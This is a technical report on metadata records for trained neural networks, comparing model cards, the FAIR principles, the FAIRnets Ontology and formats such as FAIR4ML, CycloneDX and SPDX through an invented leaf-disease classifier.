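# Machine-readable records of trained neural networks: which fields to include and how to judge them

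## What a model record is and which decisions it supports

A model record is a structured description of one trained neural network that software can search, filter and compare with other records. It consists of named fields, such as the creator, the creation date or the licence, each with a value. *Knowledge engineering for open science* (2025) also treats scientific metadata as a list of attribute-value pairs. It requires, at a minimum, that the list contain the attributes the community's standard calls for and that every value have the right type, where appropriate a term from a standard list.

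People mostly need model records when they choose among models that others have trained, for instance on the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public site for sharing models. They want to know what a model is, where it came from, whether they are allowed and able to use it for a new purpose, and whether it is recent enough. They can't determine any of this from the numbers that make up the network. A model record covers one model, whereas an AI bill of materials lists all the models, datasets and software in an AI system.

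### What a trained network consists of

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Data such as the pixels of a photograph enter the first layer, and the result leaves the last. Each layer contains neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the neuron multiplies every activation it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant known as the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

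$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j + b_i\Big)$$

*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy network that sorts pictures of animals. Its "human" neuron receives activations of 0.17 for paws, 0.76 for a head of hair and 0.98 for two legs. With weights of 0.2, 10.0 and 12.7, the sum is about 20.1, and a bias of −9 lowers it to 11.1. The "dog" neuron receives the same activations with weights of 18.0, 0.05 and 0.05. Its sum is only 3.1, a bias of −5 takes it below zero, and ReLU sets it to 0. The network therefore classifies the picture as a human. Neurons in real networks respond to much finer patterns, which nobody names in advance.

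A network's architecture is the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and the pattern of connections. A person chooses the architecture, and training sets the weights and biases. Textbooks such as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) call the weights and biases the parameters; in everyday usage "the weights" means both. A model is an architecture with a particular set of parameters, so two networks with the same architecture and different weights are different models and need separate records.

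Training needs a loss function and an optimiser. The loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, which for a classifier is the label that somebody has attached to each training example. A procedure called backpropagation then works from the output layer back to the input, as *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) explains, and finds how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The optimiser uses this to adjust the weights. In its simplest form, gradient descent, the rule is

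$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, fixes the size of the step. A tutorial from PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, sets the learning rate to 0.001, handles 64 examples at a time and goes through the whole training set five times. If the derivative for some weight is 2, one step lowers that weight by 0.002.

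Running a trained network requires only its architecture and weights. If the file format doesn't store the loss function and optimiser, anyone who wants to know them has to look in a record or the training code.

Developers often start from the weights of an existing model, called the base model, and train them further on new data. This is called fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model has a lineage, which is the chain of base models and datasets used to produce it.

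### An invented example

Later sections fill in the record of a hypothetical model, a classifier that assigns a photograph of a crop leaf to one of 12 diseases. A university laboratory built it by fine-tuning an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers that further layers can classify.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | Photographers take the training pictures, which carry a non-commercial licence |
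| June 2023 | The encoder's developers release it under the Apache License 2.0 |
| March 2026 | The laboratory fine-tunes the classifier |
| April 2026 | The laboratory creates the public repository |
| November 2026 | The laboratory corrects a mistake in the README, the repository's introductory text |

A record with one date field and one licence field would have to drop most of this.

### One licence written three ways

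The encoder's licence is a single fact, and its developers could publish it in a sentence:

> We are releasing the encoder under the Apache licence, so feel free to build on it.

A person understands this sentence immediately, although it doesn't say which version of the licence applies. Software has more trouble, because a search for "Apache" would find both this sentence and a page where the developers explain why they dropped the Apache licence.

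The same fact can stand in a semi-structured file, part fields and part prose:

```
license: apache-2.0
```

On the Hub, every model's description is a text file with a header of such lines in YAML, a notation that pairs names with values. The Hub displays the licence from the header and lets visitors filter models by it, according to Hugging Face's guide *Model Cards*. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* shows a real header with three fields, which the Hub uses to identify the model `camembert-base` as French, under the MIT licence and trained on the Oscar dataset.

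This is a large gain for very little typing, but `license` is defined in the Hub's documentation and software, so programmers elsewhere have to build that definition into their own tools. The field also accepts the value `other` with a name and a link, as in the header of the model XTTS-v1, which points to a "coqui-public-model-license". A filter can find that model, but somebody has to read the linked text to learn what the licence permits. The header can also contradict the prose below it, because the two overlap.

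In the third version every part has a fixed meaning:

```
ex:encoder  dcterms:license  spdx:Apache-2.0 .
```

This line is in Turtle, a notation for RDF, the web standard that expresses facts as a subject, a property and a value. Each of its three short names abbreviates a full web address. The second leads to Dublin Core's *License*, an entry in a vocabulary for describing resources of all kinds, which defines the property as "A legal document giving official permission to do something with the resource." The third leads to SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, which contains the full text. SPDX is a Linux Foundation project whose list gives each common licence a short identifier, a full name, the text and a permanent address, as SPDX's *Handling License Info* explains. General-purpose software can therefore identify the kind of statement and the legal text it refers to, even if it has never dealt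 with the encoder's website.

Software can generate Turtle from a metadata file. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a European research platform that requires a valid metadata file for every model in its catalogue. The platform fills in some fields itself, such as the licence and modification dates from GitHub, and converts the result into Turtle or JSON-LD, another notation for RDF. Someone still has to choose a vocabulary. Schema.org, a vocabulary for web pages, has its own *license* property with nearly the same definition, and software needs a crosswalk, a table of matching fields, to treat the two properties as equivalent.

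A statement with a fixed meaning can still be false or incomplete. The laboratory could attach the same line to its leaf classifier, with correct syntax, and still fail to mention the non-commercial terms on the photographs.

### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a document of one or two pages with every model they release. They were concerned about harm, because researchers had found systematic errors in commercial face recognition and similar systems only after companies had put them to use. The model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The proposal centres on results broken down by group. The first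 section is the most useful for a model record, as it covers the developer, date, version, type of model, training algorithm, paper, citation, licence and a contact.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector. Three lines under model details record that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto developed it in 2018, that it is version 1 and a convolutional network (a common type for images), and that it was "Pretrained for face recognition then fine-tuned with cross-entropy loss". The card names neither the base model nor a licence, although the template has a field for the licence, so a reader could not trace the detector's lineage or tell whether reuse is allowed. A second card, for a classifier of toxic comments, puts results for versions 1 and 5 side by side. The results differ drastically, which is why the paper recommends a new card with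 each release.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) says that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and that cards are unlikely to be standardised enough in the near future to prevent misleading ones. It also accepts that developers with proprietary training data might disclose only basic details about it. *EvalCards* (2025) adds that the original guidance predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Even so, *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes model cards as established practice in mainstream machine learning. That paper proposes a vocabulary for models of the forces between atoms, and it treats the Hugging Face Hub's YAML header as the structured counterpart to the cards' prose.

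### The FAIR principles and their versions for models

The structured side of the idea comes from research data. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, set out principles that grew from a 2014 workshop in Leiden. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, and *Biomedical Data Repository Concepts and Management Principles* gives a compact version:

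- **Findable:** the data have a permanent, globally unique identifier and a description in a searchable index.
- **Accessible:** people and programs can retrieve the data by that identifier, after logging in if necessary, and the description stays available when the data have gone.
- **Interoperable:** the description uses a formal, widely applicable language and refers properly to related data.
- **Reusable:** the data have a clear licence, a detailed account of their origin and a form that meets the field's standards.

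Wilkinson and colleagues intended the FAIR principles for algorithms and tools as well as data. Applying them to models has taken some rewriting, because what works for data may not work directly for other digital objects, as *FAIR for Machine Learning (FAIR4ML) Case Statement* (2024) observes. The statement comes from the Research Data Alliance (RDA), an international body that develops ways of sharing data.

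Duarte, Li and colleagues (2023) developed a detailed version of the principles for physics in *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* and tried it on a network that picks out decays of the Higgs boson. In their version, a FAIR model has its own identifier, a licence, an account of how its makers prepared the input and trained it, and explicit references to its training data and to other models or software on which it depends. For the leaf classifier, those references would point to the photographs and to the encoder. The training dataset must also be FAIR. Wilkinson and colleagues allow sensitive data to stay closed if they have a public description and clear rules of access, but data that nobody has described would fail.

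Duarte and colleagues limit their principles to using a finished model. They treat full reproducibility as a separate, higher standard that may be unreachable. It would require the loss function, the optimiser, the starting weights, the hardware and much else.

Ravi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2022), in *FAIR principles for AI models with a practical application*, published three neural networks that locate peaks in X-ray diffraction images. The models share the same architecture and training data but were prepared for different hardware and software, and each has its own identifier. They propose marking each of the four FAIR principles pass or fail, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues had described a continuum in which partial compliance is worthwhile. Pass or fail is easier to apply, but it doesn't show how much is missing. Under "findable", Ravi and colleagues require an identifier, title,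 authors, year, input and output formats, software versions, instructions and a small test set, so a model that lacks one of these gets the same mark as a model that lacks them all.

Writing about ecological data in *From FAIR to AI-FAIR*, Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues (2026) argue that even full FAIR compliance is not enough, because people may still have to do extensive work to establish whether a dataset suits a task and whether its terms permit the use. They call for scientific metadata, such as how and where observers sampled, and governance metadata, such as permissions and restrictions, alongside file structure and provenance. The leaf photographs need this metadata because a list of image files with disease labels would not show which regions or growing seasons they cover.

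### The three judgements

Wilkinson and colleagues say a program should be able to identify an unfamiliar digital object, decide whether it is useful for the task and whether licence and consent allow its use, and then act. These steps closely match judging transparency and reuse, but they do not cover currency, which has to come from another source.

**Transparency** means knowing what the model is and where it came from. The creator, version, base model, training data and architecture fields provide this information. Mitchell and colleagues note that the developer's name helps readers spot conflicts of interest, and that the version number helps them match known bugs to the right release. In the leaf example, the most informative entry may be the encoder's name, since the encoder's faults can carry over into the classifier.

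**Reuse** raises legal and practical questions. A seed company that wants to sell a diagnostic app must first deal with the non-commercial terms on the photographs. A student with no commercial plans can go straight to checking whether the model will run and suit the task, which depends on the image size and software versions it requires and the crops it covers. Mitchell and colleagues explain intended use with a similar case, a plant recogniser that may be meant for the whole world or only for the Pacific Northwest. Ravi and colleagues also want measurements of whether a model still works on data unlike those used to create it.

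**Currency** is whether the model is recent enough for a given use, and the sources cover it least. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a model's date gives some indication of which techniques and data were available to its developers. In *Making Neural Networks FAIR*, which introduced the FAIRnets Ontology for describing networks, Nguyen, Weller and colleagues (2019) hold that a creation or modification date allows a user to assess "the currency of the neural network". For the leaf classifier, both dates would be misleading. The latest modification, in November 2026, changed only some text, and the fine-tuning date of March 2026 indicates data about five years newer than the real photographs. Those photographs, from 2021, cannot show a disease that first appeared in 2023, but they may be good enough for a disease whose symptoms have not changed.

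Experts on FAIR practice have paid little attention to recording the age of a model's knowledge. In *FAIR Principles Implementation in ML/AI*, Osmenaj, Sharma and colleagues (2025) surveyed 67 specialists, then 54 of them again, to settle on ten recommended practices for models. A practice was included if at least 60% of respondents gave it the top rating. Clear licences and rich metadata met this threshold in the first round, and permanent identifiers met it in the second. None of the ten involves recording a date, so a laboratory could follow them all and still leave users unable to tell how old its model's knowledge is.

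## How the FAIRnets Ontology describes a neural network

The FAIRnets Ontology is a vocabulary for describing neural networks in RDF. Nguyen and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published it in 2019 as the Neural Network Ontology and revised it in 2020. Its own terms begin with `nno:` because of the original name. They used it to describe thousands of networks from GitHub. These descriptions make up the FAIRnets knowledge graph, a set of linked RDF statements that software can query as a whole.

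The ontology borrows from model cards and from PMML and ONNX, two file formats for moving models between programs. A FAIRnets record contains only a description of the network and a link to the code, whereas an ONNX file contains the network itself, so another program can run it.

Klampanos, Davvetas and colleagues proposed an ontology for neural networks in *ANNETT-O* in April 2018, although according to the 2019 paper no standard one existed. ANNETT-O's terms cover the configuration of deep learning models, their training and experiments with them, so it and the FAIRnets Ontology probably use different names for many of the same things.

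### The general fields

The general fields describe a network without going into its structure. Most of them come from Dublin Core and begin with `dc:`.

- `dc:creator` identifies the author or owner by a web address, so that two people with the same name stay distinct.
- `nno:dataset` identifies the training data.
- `dc:created` and `dc:modified` give the dates from which, the authors claim, a user can judge how current the network is.
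- `dc:license` tells a user whether they may change the network and pass it on.
- `dc:references` points to scientific papers, and `rdfs:seeAlso` to anything else of interest.
- `nno:hasRepositoryLink` leads to the repository, the project folder on GitHub that holds the code and sometimes the weights.

A record can also have a name and a free-text description. Nguyen and colleagues expect users to learn the network's intended use from them.

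Suppose that the university laboratory from the earlier example writes a record for its leaf classifier by hand. It has published a paper, allows only research use of the weights, and trained the network with Adam, a common optimiser. The record could look like this:

```
ex:leaf-classifier
    a                      nno:CNN ;
    rdfs:label             "Leaf disease classifier" ;
    dc:creator             ex:plant-laboratory ;
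    nno:dataset            ex:leaf-photographs ;
    dc:created             "2026-03-16T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
    dc:license             ex:research-only-terms ;
    dc:references          ex:leaf-paper ;
    nno:hasRepositoryLink  ex:leaf-repository ;
    nno:hasOptimizer       nno:Adam ;
    nno:hasLossFunction    nno:CategoricalCrossentropy ;
    nno:hasLayer           ex:layer-1 .
```

ex:layer-1
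    a                          nno:Conv2D ;
    nno:hasActivationFunction  nno:relu ;
    nno:hasKernelSize          3 ;
    nno:hasStride              2 ;
    nno:hasPadding             "same" .
```

The word `a` means "is a", and a semicolon means the next line is about the same subject. Some of the `nno:` names, such as those for the optimiser and the kernel size, are readable stand-ins, so anyone reusing the record will need the exact spellings from the ontology.

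The record has no `dc:modified` line because nobody has changed the network since March. It also omits the encoder the laboratory started from. Nguyen and colleagues describe no field for a base model or for a model's version. The laboratory could put the encoder under `rdfs:seeAlso`, but software could not then distinguish it from a link to a blog post.

### The model and layer fields

The model fields cover the optimiser, the loss function and the layers. The ontology supplies ready-made values for these, such as Adam, Adagrad and RMSprop for the optimiser. It divides loss functions into those for classification, where the network chooses a category, and those for regression, where it predicts a number. Binary cross-entropy is in the classification group. Unlike a plain list of field names, this grouping lets a search for all networks with a classification loss find a record that mentions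 only binary cross-entropy.

Most of the FAIRnets Ontology consists of classes grouped under broader classes. The 2019 version had 80 classes, 71 of them subclasses of another class, and only 24 properties of its own. Nguyen and colleagues took the layer types and loss functions from Keras, a Python library for building neural networks. Someone describing a network with a newer kind of layer may therefore have to add a term for it first, which the ontology allows.

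The layer fields go one level deeper. In a convolutional layer, a small window moves across the picture and the layer calculates one number at each stop. The kernel size is the width of the window in pixels, the stride is how far the window moves each time, and padding is a border of zeros around the picture. Together they determine the size of the layer's output. For a picture $n$ pixels wide, a kernel of size $k$ and a stride of $s$, the width of the output without padding is

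$$\left\lfloor \frac{n-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With the values in the record above, a picture 224 pixels wide would give an output 111 values wide. Keras's "same" padding adds enough zeros to make it 112. The difference matters to a programmer connecting the layer to another that requires an input exactly 112 values wide.

With enough of these settings, a programmer could rebuild the architecture and train it from scratch, even if the repository doesn't contain the weights.

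### Asking a question of the records

Users query RDF data in a language called SPARQL. For example, a query can request all recurrent networks published in 2018. Recurrent networks process a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time.

```
SELECT ?network ?repository
WHERE {
    ?network  a                      nno:RNN ;
              dc:created             ?date ;
              nno:hasRepositoryLink  ?repository .
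    FILTER ( YEAR(?date) = 2018 )
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks for the software to fill. The software finds every network that is an `nno:RNN` and has both a date and a repository link, then keeps those dated 2018.

A network must satisfy every line of the query to appear in the results, so the query omits networks with missing data without warning. It also omits a network if someone entered the date as the text "spring 2018", because the `YEAR` function fails. The network type is an even bigger obstacle. In the 2019 version of the graph, the software inferred the type from the layers, which were known for only 116 of 2,154 networks. Four of those 116 were recurrent, so the query could have returned at most four results, even if many of the other 2,038 networks were recurrent too.

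Nguyen and Weller (2019), in *FAIRnets Search*, built a web page on top of the graph for people who don't know SPARQL. It searches each network's title and description for keywords and ranks the results by how often the keywords occur. Users who know SPARQL could write their own queries or start from a ready-made query, such as one that lists all networks with at most ten layers.

Nguyen and Weller also present the page as a way to find networks by training dataset. A user types "mnist", a well-known set of handwritten digits, and gets the networks whose descriptions contain that word. But they concede that information about datasets is only implicit in the descriptions, so this search can't distinguish a network trained on MNIST from one whose developer merely compares it with MNIST models. A search on the `nno:dataset` field could do so if the field had a value.

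### How the authors filled in the general fields

Nguyen and colleagues generated the FAIRnets records automatically. They searched GitHub through its API, an interface that lets programs request data, and copied GitHub's fields into the matching fields of the ontology. The table shows the main matching fields and the values they would hold for the leaf classifier, assuming the laboratory put an Apache licence on its code.

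| FAIRnets field | Source on GitHub | Value for the leaf classifier |
|---|---|---|
| `dc:creator` | Owner of the repository | The laboratory's GitHub account |
| `dc:created` | Date the repository was created | April 2026 |
| `dc:modified` | Date of the repository's last update | November 2026 |
| `dc:license` | Licence of the repository | Apache License 2.0 |
| `dc:references` | Links to scientific papers in the README | Perhaps the laboratory's paper, perhaps the encoder's |
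| `nno:hasRepositoryLink` | Address of the repository | Correct |
| `nno:dataset` | None | Empty |

Only the repository link is certain to match what a careful person would have written. The creation date is a month late and the modification date is when the README was corrected, though such mistakes can be far larger for other models. The licence is the most serious problem, because a seed company filtering for licences that permit commercial use would find the leaf classifier, although the laboratory allows only research use of the weights.

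The table that maps GitHub's fields to the ontology has no source for `nno:dataset`, because GitHub has no field for training data. The extraction could not fill it through this mapping, so the schema looks more complete than the records made from it. Anyone judging a collection of model records should check how many records have a value in each field, as well as which fields the schema lists.

Even the fields that GitHub does have are often empty. In the 2019 version, only 531 of the 2,154 networks (about 25%) had a licence. Of these, 446 had the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, and 38 had version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes software based on the code to publish their source code too.

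### How they obtained the architecture

GitHub has no fields for layers or loss functions either, so Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of getting this information. In 2019 they looked for files ending in `.h5`, the format in which Keras could save a trained network, and opened them with Keras. Such a file can contain the trained network's layers, activation functions, loss function and optimiser. But trained networks take up a lot of space, and many developers upload only the code, so Nguyen and colleagues had the architecture of only 116 networks, or 5.4%.

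For the 2020 revision, a parser extracted the architecture from Python code without running it. The parser breaks the code into its grammatical parts and picks out the commands that create layers. This is much safer than running thousands of strangers' programs, and it doesn't require the training data or the right software versions. The new graph described 18,463 networks from 9,516 repositories.

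The price is that code may not show what it will do. Take these three lines:

```
model = Sequential()
for size in layer_sizes:
    model.add(Dense(size, activation="relu"))
```

The last line adds a dense layer, in which every neuron receives every activation from the previous layer. The loop runs that line once for each number in `layer_sizes`. If the numbers are in a separate settings file, a parser can find one dense layer of unknown size, but the running program might build five. A developer can also leave several versions of a network in the same file and train only the last.

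### How accurate the records are

Nguyen and colleagues checked the general fields of 50 random records by hand and found all 50 correct. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

The check compared the records with the values on GitHub, so a record counted as correct if the software had copied those values faithfully. The leaf classifier's record, with an Apache licence and a creation date of April 2026, would have passed. The result shows that the copying worked, but it doesn't estimate how many records describe their models correctly.

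The architecture could be checked against a better reference, the saved model files. In 54% of 1,343 files, the architecture matched what the parser had extracted from the code.

Parser errors may not explain all of the disagreement. If a developer trains a network, saves it and then adds a layer to the code, the file and the code describe different networks, and both descriptions are accurate. The 1,343 files also come only from repositories whose owners uploaded a trained model, and other repositories may be easier or harder to parse. Still, someone who downloads trained weights needs to know their architecture, and on this evidence the parsed description is wrong or incomplete nearly half the time. It may be good enough for a rough search, such as for networks with a convolutional layer, but it isn't reliable enough for rebuilding a network without looking at the code.

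Reading the saved files also caused problems. When Nguyen and colleagues counted activation functions in the 2019 data, ReLU was the most common, followed by "Merge" and "Bias Add". Neither is an activation function. Merging combines the outputs of several layers, and the bias is added before the activation function is applied. They also found no use of tanh, even though Keras's standard recurrent layers use it by default and the data included four recurrent networks. The software had probably recorded the wrong part of some layers. A rule limiting `nno:hasActivationFunction` to the ontology's list of activation functions would have caught "Merge" and "Bias Add", but not the missing tanh.

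### Describing a repository and describing a model

Most of the errors in the general fields arise because FAIRnets takes values that describe a GitHub repository and attaches them to a neural network. For the creator field, Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that the repository's owner published the network or at least knows what the repository contains. That is reasonable for a student's project, but it fails when somebody uploads a copy of another person's network or when a company's account holds the work of 30 employees.

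The assumption is weaker still when a repository contains more than one network. The 2020 graph averages 1.9 networks per repository, so networks often share one. Suppose the laboratory adds a smaller classifier for mobile phones to its repository in October 2026, trained by a different student on different photographs. Both classifiers would get the same creator, creation date, licence and list of papers. Their records would differ only in the architecture, if the parser had extracted it, and a user might conclude that the phone version was six months older than it is.

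The 2019 version went further and used the repository's full name, such as `plant-lab/leaf-classifier`, as the network's unique identifier, so the two classifiers would count as a single network.

RDF makes it easy to avoid the confusion, because a repository can have a description of its own:

```
ex:leaf-repository
    dc:creator  ex:plant-laboratory ;
    dc:created  "2026-04-14T09:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
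    dc:license  spdx:Apache-2.0 .

ex:leaf-classifier
    dc:created             "2026-03-16T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
    dc:license             ex:research-only-terms ;
    nno:hasRepositoryLink  ex:leaf-repository .

ex:phone-classifier
    dc:created             "2026-10-05T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime ;
    nno:hasRepositoryLink  ex:leaf-repository .
```

Software can fill in the first block automatically and accurately. Someone who knows when the laboratory trained each network, and on what terms it offers them, has to fill in the other two. The phone classifier has no licence in this example because nobody has decided on one, but the seed company can at least see from the empty field that it needs to ask.

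Under this arrangement, a model's date stays blank if it is unknown, so searches by date in a large catalogue return fewer results. A search page can still offer the repository's date, provided it labels that date as a substitute.

### The FAIR tests

In 2019 Nguyen and colleagues argued that their data met every requirement of the FAIR principles. By the 2020 revision they had tested FAIRnets against each detailed requirement. Although the project was meant to make networks easier to find, it failed the test for F4, which requires a searchable index. The graph had its own search page, but people had to know about FAIRnets before they could use it.

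The authors only assumed that FAIRnets would pass three other tests:

- **A2 (lasting descriptions):** The 2019 paper points out that a FAIRnets record survives if a developer deletes the repository. That is true only while somebody keeps the graph itself online.
- **R1.2 (origin):** FAIRnets can show which repository a record came from, but for the network's own origins it has the repository's owner and an empty dataset field.
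- **R1.3 (the field's standards):** This is difficult to test when a field has several competing vocabularies and no agreed standard.

The ontology's licence field is set to CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. The 2019 paper names the same licence but adds that nobody may use the ontology commercially. This contradiction undermines an otherwise good field, because a lawyer would have to ask the authors which terms they meant.

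### Whether FAIRnets is still maintained

FAIRnets shows little sign of maintenance since 2020. The ontology and the graph have permanent web addresses from w3id.org, but these aren't evidence of upkeep. *Permanent Identifiers for the Web*, the service's own description, explains that it forwards each request to the information's current location. If the university's server closes and nobody updates the forwarding rule, the permanent address will stop working.

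The data are also on Zenodo, a public archive for research files, which makes them less dependent on the university. The entry *FAIRnets Dataset* (2019) contains a single file of 87.9 megabytes, dated 9 April 2019 and labelled version 2.0. Its description doesn't give the number of networks. The date suggests that the file holds the 2019 collection, but the version number might mean it holds the revised one, so a user has to open the file to find out. The 2019 paper, the paper on the search page and the 2020 revision each cite a different Zenodo entry, so anyone who reports a result from FAIRnets should say which entry they used.

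Later work on similar vocabularies seems to have overlooked FAIRnets. *An Industry-Ready Machine Learning Ontology* (2026) observes that few machine learning ontologies are published, maintained and open to the public, and discusses five earlier ones without mentioning FAIRnets. *MLSea*, by Dasoulas, Yang and Dimou, also leaves it out of its survey of earlier work. That paper presents a much larger knowledge graph, with 1.44 billion statements about datasets, experiments, software and papers. The authors' university, KU Leuven, has promised to maintain the MLSea ontology for at least ten years, and users can report problems on GitHub. The 2019 FAIRnets paper contains no comparable promise, only plans for extensions.

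The fields remain useful as a checklist even if the service has stopped. A laboratory that wants to use the `nno:` terms in its own records should first check that the ontology's address still works, and keep a copy of the file.

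## Choosing a format and a list of required fields

The FAIRnets Ontology has detailed fields for a network's structure, but it shows little sign of maintenance. Anyone writing a model record now will probably use one of five other formats.

| Format | Maintainer | Version | Main strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face header | Hugging Face | Unnumbered | Search and filtering on the Hub | Creator and dates |
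| FAIR4ML | A Research Data Alliance group | 0.1.0 | Links to base model and datasets | Loss function and optimiser |
| CycloneDX | OWASP Foundation and Ecma International | 1.7 | Lineage and files | Date of the model |
| SPDX AI profile | Linux Foundation | 3.0 and later | Licences and links to datasets | Training details, mostly free text |
| DataCite | DataCite | 4.x | Citation | Anything specific to models |

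OWASP is a non-profit foundation for software security, and Ecma International is a standards body. DataCite registers DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals also use for their articles.

### What each format can hold

The Hugging Face header is the quickest to write. For the leaf classifier, it could look like this:

```
license: other
license_name: leaf-research-only
license_link: LICENSE
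base_model: encoder-lab/image-encoder
datasets:
  - plant-lab/leaf-photographs
pipeline_tag: image-classification
```

The header has no field for the creator or any date. The Hub instead shows the account that owns the repository and the time of its last change, the same substitution that caused errors in FAIRnets. *A Survey on Metadata for Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Gesese, Chen and colleagues) also reports that publishers follow the header's schema unevenly and that the Hub's API does not enforce it.

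FAIR4ML extends schema.org with terms for models. According to ZB MED's *Research Data Alliance FAIR4ML*, its designers aligned it with Croissant, a format for describing datasets. The leaf classifier's record in FAIR4ML might begin:

```
ex:leaf-classifier
    a                      fair4ml:MLModel ;
    schema:author          ex:plant-laboratory ;
    schema:dateCreated     "2026-03-16"^^xsd:date ;
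    schema:license         ex:research-only-terms ;
    fair4ml:fineTunedFrom  ex:encoder ;
    fair4ml:trainedOn      ex:leaf-photographs ;
    fair4ml:intendedUse    "Research on diseases of crop leaves" .
```

*FAIR4ML Metadata Schema* (Castro, Garijo and colleagues, 2024) has a proper place for the encoder, which the FAIRnets record lacks. It lists 47 properties, of which 13 are new and the rest come from schema.org and CodeMeta, a vocabulary for software. Four of the new properties separate the datasets used for training, validation, testing and later evaluation. The schema has no property for the loss function or the optimiser. It also doesn't mark any property as required, so each publisher or catalogue has to decide which ones to require.

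That list is a draft from June 2024. The group released version 0.1.0 in October as *FAIR4ML-schema* (2024), so anyone who copies the names above should check them against that version.

CycloneDX is a format for bills of materials that has covered models since version 1.5. Ecma International publishes it as the standard ECMA-424, whose second edition dates from December 2025. In CycloneDX a model is a component, like a software library, and its `pedigree` lists the models it came from:

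```
"type": "machine-learning-model",
"name": "leaf-classifier",
"pedigree": {
  "ancestors": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "image-encoder" }
  ]
}
```

An ancestor can have its own bill of materials, so software can trace the lineage back until it reaches an ancestor without one. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (March 2026) recommends `pedigree` for models that have been fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another file format or given extra layers. Datasets can also be listed as components, with their own origins and licences. If the data is private or isn't kept in an organised collection, a publisher can describe it briefly in the model's entry.

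The fields for the model itself are older. OWASP CycloneDX based them on a TensorFlow toolkit that is no longer active, and it plans significant improvements. Until then, a publisher has to put the loss function and optimiser into general-purpose pairs of names and values:

```
"properties": [
  { "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:optimizer",
    "value": "Adam" },
  { "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:loss_function",
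    "value": "categorical_crossentropy" }
]
```

The publisher chooses the last part of each name. Another publisher might write `optimiser` or `training_optimizer`, and a search for one spelling would miss the others. Even the guide uses `tune_method` in an example and `tune_methods` in the explanation below it.

Another of its examples contains a false value in a valid format. The language model Qwen-7B has a score of 58.2 on a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval doesn't include the score, apparently because the writer centred it on the confidence level, 95%. For a test of about 14,000 questions, it should run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. A program that checks only the format would accept either interval.

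OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon* announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. In that version, a claim in a bill of materials will come with its author, evidence and degree of confidence, which would help a reader who doubts a value. Existing bills of materials will still work, so there is little reason to wait for version 2.0.

SPDX, better known for its licence list, is also a format for bills of materials. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, introduced a set of fields for models, called the AI profile, and a similar profile for datasets. The AI profile's fields include limitations, energy use, preprocessing and sensitive personal data. The ISO standard for SPDX dates from 2021,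 before the AI profile existed, so a customer who wants these fields should specify version 3.0 or later.

DataCite's schema has six required properties: identifier, creator, title, publisher, publication year and resource type. The Zenodo archive uses this schema and gives every upload a DOI. Gesese and colleagues point out that DataCite has no technical fields for models and is hard to extend. It therefore works best alongside another format, to give the model a permanent identifier and a correct citation.

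### A crosswalk for seven fields

The table shows where each format keeps the fields that matter most in this report.

| Field | Hugging Face header | FAIR4ML | CycloneDX | SPDX AI profile | DataCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | None (account name) | `schema:author` | `manufacturer` | `originatedBy` | `creator` |
| Dates | None (repository history) | `schema:dateCreated`, `schema:dateModified`, `schema:datePublished` | None for the model (`timestamp` dates the bill) | `builtTime`, `releaseTime` | `date`, with a type such as "Created" |
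| Dataset | `datasets` | `fair4ml:trainedOn` | `datasets` | `trainedOn` relationship | `relatedIdentifier` |
| Licence | `license` | `schema:license` | `licenses` | `hasDeclaredLicense` relationship | `rights` |
| Base model | `base_model` | `fair4ml:fineTunedFrom` | `pedigree` | `descendantOf` relationship | `relatedIdentifier`, with the type "IsDerivedFrom" |
| Loss function | None | None | Name and value chosen by publisher | `hyperparameter` or free text | None |
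| Optimiser | None | None | Name and value chosen by publisher | `hyperparameter` or free text | None |

Two fields in the same row don't always mean the same thing. A program can copy every model in `fair4ml:fineTunedFrom` to the CycloneDX `pedigree`, because fine-tuning is one kind of descent, but copying in the other direction can introduce errors. If a company compresses the leaf classifier for phones without further training, CycloneDX would correctly list the original as an ancestor, but a program that copied this entry into `fair4ml:fineTunedFrom` would falsely record fine-tuning.

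Gesese and colleagues describe SSSOM, a format that addresses this problem. For each pair of fields, it records whether the match is exact or one field is broader, and how confident the person matching them was. Their example of an exact match is `creator` in DataCite and `author` in schema.org. Experts still have to make most matches by hand, which is slow and leads to errors.

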